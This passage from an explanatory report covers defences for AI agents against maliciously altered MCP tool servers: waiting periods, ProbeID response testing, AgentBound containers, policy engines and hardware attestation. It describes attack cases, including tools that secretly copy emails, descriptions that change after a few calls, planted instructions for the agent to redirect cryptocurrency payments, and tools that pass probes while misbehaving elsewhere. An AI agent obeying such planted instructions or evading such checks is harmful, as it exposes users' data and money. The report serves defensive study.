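Urgent fixes are harder to handle. A company that waits 14 days for every release leaves each known flaw open for 14 days. If it exempts security updates, an attacker can describe a malicious release as one. Lagermann's next-morning updates, for instance, could include a release only hours old. Before making an exception, the company can check that an independent advisory describes the flaw, that the release came through the project's usual build process and that the changed code matches the stated purpose. The MemOS attack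 would have failed the second check.

The waiting period has to cover libraries as well as the server's own package. In Corelight's lab, a rule that checked only the server's version would have missed the new libraries arriving each day, because the server itself stayed on the same old release. Users cannot impose a delay on a remote server, because its operator decides when new code starts running.

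## Testing behaviour and limiting what a tool can reach

When a tool's definition and version number stay the same, a defender can still test its answers, restrict what it can reach, or ask for proof of which code is running. Tests may reveal that the tool has changed. Restrictions limit the damage even if nobody notices the change. Proof of which code is running matters most for remote servers, because the user never receives their files.

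### Comparing answers with a trusted record

ProbeID, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, records a tool's responses when an organisation approves it and later checks whether they are still the same:

1. At approval, a program generates test inputs, called probes, from the tool's input schema. They include extreme values, items from lists of permitted values, and calls with and without optional arguments.
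2. The program sends the probes to the trusted tool and stores the responses, leaving out details that change every time, such as timestamps.
3. Before the agent uses the tool on a later occasion, ProbeID secretly picks some of the stored probes and sends them again.
4. It scores each new response from 0 (the same as the stored one) to 1 (completely different) and averages the scores.
5. It accepts the tool if the average is low enough. Otherwise it abstains, and the application can ask a person to decide.

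If several tools are presented as the trusted one, ProbeID sends them all the same probes and chooses the one with the lowest average. It chooses none if the two lowest averages are too close together. In a test with eight impostors that copied the genuine tool's description, ProbeID chose the right tool in 95.6% of cases, while methods that relied on descriptions did little better than guessing.

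### How many probes are enough

Chen and colleagues proved that ProbeID will pick the right tool with a chosen level of confidence if the number of probes, m, satisfies:

m > (2/γ²) × ln(2(n + k)/δ)

Here, n is the number of tools originally in the registry and k is the number of impostors that may have joined them, so n + k is the largest possible number of candidates. δ is the accepted chance of picking a wrong tool, and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin, γ, is the smallest gap between the genuine tool's expected score and that of any wrong tool. For example, if the genuine tool always repeats its stored answers and the only impostor gives completely different answers to half the probes, γ is 0.5.

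With ten candidates and a 5% chance of error, 2(n + k)/δ is 400, and its natural logarithm is about 5.99. A margin of 0.5 then requires 48 probes per candidate, and a margin of 0.1 requires 1,199. Adding candidates has much less effect. Doubling them to 20 raises the 48 probes only to 54.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. If m independent scores each lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The chance that this happens to any of the candidates is at most n + k times as large. If every average differs from its expected value by less than half the margin γ, the genuine tool has the lowest average. Setting ε to γ/2 and the total chance of failure to δ gives the formula.

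The result holds only if the genuine tool is among the candidates and the stored responses came from an honest tool. It also requires that ProbeID choose the probes at random and that earlier calls not affect later responses.

A rug pull often breaks the first assumption, because the malicious version replaces the approved one and becomes the only candidate. ProbeID can then compare it only with the stored answers, and accepts or refuses it according to a fixed cut-off. Setting n + k to 1 in the formula gives the number of probes that ensures a 95% chance of refusing the altered tool, which is 30 for a margin of 0.5 and 738 for a margin of 0.1.

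The margin also depends on how ProbeID scores a difference. One altered speed converter changed only one of several fields in its response. Its margin was 0.162 when ProbeID gave partial credit for the unchanged fields, and 0.809 with exact matching, which scores any difference as 1. The formula for a single candidate requires 282 probes with partial credit and 12 with exact matching. However, exact matching fails when a genuine tool's responses vary. One genuine tool added the time to every response and so never matched its own record, which led ProbeID to accept every altered version of it.

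### What the tests caught in an agent

Chen and colleagues also gave an agent 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced these servers with altered versions that had the same names and definitions. They then repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find out which answers had been wrong.

Without ProbeID, the agent received wrong values in 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could check, with at least one wrong value in 15 of the 16 tasks. With ProbeID, it received wrong values in 20 of 1,159 calls, and the number of affected tasks fell to 9. Two further runs gave the same numbers of affected tasks. ProbeID refused 102 calls to the altered servers and none to the genuine ones. The benchmark's own measure recorded every task as a success with or without ProbeID, so an operator who looked only for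 failed tasks would have missed the problem.

This protection required 126,428 probes for an agent that made 1,323 calls. With exact matching and at most 32 probes per check, ProbeID needed 8,412 probes and left 8 tasks tainted. The researchers chose these settings after seeing earlier results, so they may work less well on other servers.

All the remaining wrong values in the main experiment came from two altered tools that passed every check. One calculates the determinant of a stored matrix. ProbeID's probes named matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine and altered versions both reported that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool converts batches of measurements. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a type of conversion that the researchers had altered.

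Both tools matched their stored answers on every probe, so their margin was zero and sending more probes could not have helped. Better probes might have helped; for instance, a tester who understood the first tool would create a matrix before asking for its determinant.

ProbeID can also miss rare changes and changes to tools whose answers vary. In a separate study, the researchers altered the answers to about one input in twenty, and ProbeID still accepted 14 of 22 local tools. It also accepted a weather tool after they altered every answer, because the genuine tool's answers varied so much from one call to the next.

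An attacker who learns the probes can answer them correctly and misbehave on everything else. This is a particular problem with remote servers, because the operator receives each probe and can record it. ProbeID's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adapts this way. Each probe is also a real call, so testing a tool that sends payments requires a safe copy or a test account.

A tool can fail the test after a harmless update. When the researchers reworded only the error messages, as a legitimate update might, ProbeID refused all 16 tools whose responses changed. Someone then has to investigate the change and, if it is harmless, record the new responses.

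### Correct answers with hidden actions

A tool that answers correctly while secretly sending data elsewhere, as postmark-mcp did, passes every ProbeID check. Its responses match the stored ones, so its average score is 0 however many probes ProbeID sends. The genuine and altered versions count as the same tool under the definition used in the proof.

A tester can also check a test account's email log for unexpected recipients, but this works only if the tool misbehaves in that account too and sends its copies of emails through that account.

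### Confining a local tool

Confinement limits a tool to the files, network destinations and accounts it needs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for MCP servers. Each server comes with a list of the general permissions it needs, such as reading files or using the internet. When the server starts, the user narrows these to particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that includes only the approved folders and settings. A firewall blocks connections to any address the user hasn't approved.

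This gives MCP a permission list like the one Chrome enforces for extensions. If Daily Wallpaper's code started searching the Documents folder while the tool's definition, version number and signature stayed the same, it would still find no such folder in its container. If the provider added file access to the tool's permission list, the client could detect the addition and ask the user.

Bühler and colleagues first tested AgentBound on a server they had written to steal a login key. Without restrictions, the server stole the key. When they blocked network access, it could read the key but not send it. When they also blocked access to the file containing the key, it could not read the key.

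They then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks involving eight of them, including two servers that had switched to an attacker's web address and one whose tool description changed after the third call. It partly stopped a ninth, which combined several attacks, and failed on the other five. In one failure, a malicious description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, using another server that was allowed to make them. In another, the attack exploited a flaw in a server's database queries, and AgentBound had to let the server use its database. The sample is small, but in each failure the attack either used permitted access or did not need the computer's files and network connections at all.

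The container slowed each operation by an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine, and added a few tenths of a second to each server's startup.

Writing accurate permission lists is harder. The researchers used language models to generate these lists from the code of 296 popular servers, then contacted 96 development teams, most of which did not reply. Developers of 21 servers accepted 17 lists and rejected 4, which is the basis for the reported finding that 80.9% of the lists were correct. In a check of 48 servers, the generated lists agreed with human-written ones on 96.5% of individual permissions. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which are more likely to stop a server from working than to expose the user.

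AgentBound's container downloads and installs the server's package before the firewall takes effect, so malicious code that runs during installation could still contact the attacker. An organisation could avoid this by installing the package beforehand in a container with no private files.

A user cannot put someone else's remote server in a container, so they can only limit the accounts it may use and the data the agent sends to it.

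### Checking each call

An application can also restrict the agent's calls. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a list of permitted tools for each server. ("Attested" means backed by a signed statement about the server, not by proof from its hardware.) For Google's Gmail server, the list includes tools for searching messages and creating drafts. If the server adds a tool for deleting every message, the agent cannot call it. This prevents the simplest form of silent capability expansion, but Metere acknowledges that the list does not stop a server from misbehaving within a permitted tool.

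Bhatt and colleagues propose that ETDI include a finer check as well as signatures. Before each call, a program called a policy engine checks the tool's identity, the action, the target and circumstances such as the user, time and purpose against the organisation's rules, then permits or refuses the call. For an email, the action might be `SendEmail` and the target the recipient's address. Rules can also govern sequences of calls, for example by preventing one tool from triggering another or limiting how often a tool runs.

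The ETDI paper doesn't measure how well this works. It warns that the checks add delay and that the rules take expertise to write. The system also depends on every call going through the policy engine with accurate information.

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested a similar approach with two separately written programs that checked each call's sender, operation and target against recorded permissions. Both programs blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. In another experiment, with a live model and 24 tasks, attackers achieved four of their goals without the checks, while both programs blocked every call that would have helped an attacker. One program added about 0.3 milliseconds to the time needed to copy a file.

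Such checks work well against rewritten descriptions because they examine what the agent is trying to do, regardless of the text that persuaded it. They offer less protection against changed code, because a tool's code runs after the check and can do something different from what the call requested. Liu's design relies on the software connecting to each tool to report correctly which resource the tool will use, and treats malicious connecting software as out of scope.

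### Why an email tool remains dangerous

Suppose a company lets an agent email invoices to customers, and an update makes the email tool malicious. Each restriction in the table stops one form of misuse but leaves another possible:

| Restriction | What it stops | What the malicious tool can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The tool cannot read the computer's files | Stealing documents from the disk | Misuse the messages that the agent gives it |
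| The tool can connect only to the email provider | Uploading messages to the attacker's server | Tell the provider to send the attacker a copy |
| A policy engine checks the agent's call | Calls that name a forbidden recipient | Add a recipient after the check |
| The email provider accepts only listed recipients | Sending messages to any other address | Change the text of an invoice to a listed customer |

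The provider's list would have stopped postmark-mcp, because the provider handles each message after the tool's code has run. But a company that often writes to new customers can't list them all in advance. It could ask an employee to confirm each new address, although frequent requests would lead to approval fatigue. Even a complete list would not stop the tool from replacing the bank account number on an invoice.

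The company can still reduce the possible loss. A daily limit on messages would restrict how many a malicious tool could send. If the agent can only create drafts, an employee can check each message before sending it.

Liu also tested a way to keep confidential text from tools that should not receive it. When the agent reads a protected document, it gets a reference instead of the text, and it can pass that reference only to approved destinations. This method blocked every leak attempted through a reference, but it does not help if the agent has already obtained the text another way and includes it in a message to a permitted recipient.

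### Proving which code a remote server runs

Even after experts have reviewed a remote server's source code, its users need evidence that the operator is running that code. The evidence must show that the program was built from the reviewed source and that the server is running that program.

Reproducible builds provide the first kind of evidence. A build turns source code into a program that a computer can run. If the build is reproducible, the same source and build tools always produce an identical program, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the result with the published version. A verification service does this for F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps, and publishes the results, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026).

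Rebuilding can expose malicious code inserted during the build, but not malicious code in the source itself. It can also miss an attack through the compiler, the program that translates the source code. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) explains that if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, they all produce the same malicious program. Users benefit only if somebody rebuilds the program and installation software acts on the results. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) reports that very few independent verifiers exist.

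A reproducible build is not enough for a remote server, because the operator can publish one program and run another. Hardware attestation addresses this problem using a trusted execution environment, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as an isolated environment that protects code and data even if the operating system is compromised.

When a program starts in such an environment, the hardware computes a hash of the program's initial code and configuration, called a measurement. To check the measurement, the client sends a random number, and the hardware returns a signed report containing both. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The client verifies the signature, which depends on a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for, and compares the measurement with the approved one.

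The client must also check that the report describes the program it is connected to. Otherwise, the operator could get a report from an honest server and send the user's calls to a different one. Archestra explains that an early project, attestable-mcp-server, prevents this by including a hash of the connection's encryption key in the evidence. ecosyste.ms (2025) dates the project to March 2025.

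Attestation could therefore reveal changes that a comparison of tool definitions would miss. Suppose a client stores the measurement of a remote email server at approval. If the operator then adds a line of code that copies every message, the measurement changes, and the client can refuse to connect. This works even if the source code is secret. But a harmless update also changes the measurement, and a user who cannot see the code has no way to tell it from a malicious one.

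*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way for companies to keep their code private while letting users check that a server runs the program built from audited source. The build runs in a trusted execution environment, which certifies that source code with a certain hash produced a program with a certain measurement. An auditor reviews the source privately, and users still have to trust that auditor. *Kettle* (2026) presents an open-source system that issues similar certificates without requiring builds to be reproducible.

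A public transparency log, a permanent list that developers can add to but cannot secretly edit, can make these releases visible. If clients refuse any program whose measurement is not in the log, an operator cannot give one customer a special version without leaving a public record, which remains even if the operator later restores the old code. However, a log entry doesn't show that a release is safe. If the entry contains only a hash, investigators also need the source code or the program itself to find out what the release did.

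### What attestation cannot prove

*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Somebody still has to review the code. The counter in the Deadbugz server was there from the beginning, so attestation would have produced the same measurement before and after the server began returning malicious definitions. The same is true of a program that waits for a certain date before turning malicious.

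The measurement also describes the program as it was at launch. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) states that a successful check is evidence that the system started with the approved software. The program might later download new instructions or read a setting from a database. If the reviewed code lets the operator set an extra email recipient in that database, the operator can start copying messages to that recipient without changing the measurement. Intel's TDX also has measurements that can change while a program runs, but they help only if the software records the relevant changes in them.

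Attestation evidence is also only as reliable as the hardware. Users have to trust the manufacturer, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the processor's protection may be able to defeat it. Attestation of one server does not cover other services it sends data to.

### Deployment in 2026

Wilde and colleagues examined 115 applications that use trusted execution environments and found that outsiders could rarely match the running program to its source code. Of these, 88 did not provide both the source code and a finished program or measurement to compare it with. The researchers reproduced 10 of the other 27, including 3 that required unpublished information from the developers. In all, 105 of the 115 applications (91%) were not reproducible. A client can still detect that such a program has changed, but the user cannot confirm that the program was built from the published source.

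Many of the causes the researchers found were ordinary problems, such as incomplete instructions or missing libraries. Some projects made reproduction impossible by design. One version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, had public source code, but its official build depended on a key the developers kept secret. Of the 12 developers the researchers interviewed, 10 said reproducibility was not a priority or that they did not consider it during development.

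The researchers reproduced 3 of the 7 non-academic projects that used build tools designed for reproducibility, compared with 3 of the 57 that did not specify a main build system. This suggests that developers could make more projects reproducible with existing tools.

A talk at an industry conference, *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), noted that MCP has no standard way to link a tool call to hardware attestation. Rostamzadeh and colleagues looked at MCP defences more generally and found that most focus on tools, while gaps persist in the host application, the connection and the software supply chain.

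*cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes a gateway that checks an agent's calls inside a trusted execution environment, where the agent cannot interfere with the rules. The gateway's developers released a preview in June 2026. Attesting the gateway proves which code checks the calls, but not which code runs on a separate tool server that receives them.

Attestation is already available commercially for other services. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains how customers can verify the environment hosting their AI model before sending it any data. To do the same for tools, MCP servers would need a common format for attestation evidence, and clients would have to check that evidence before sending each server any data.
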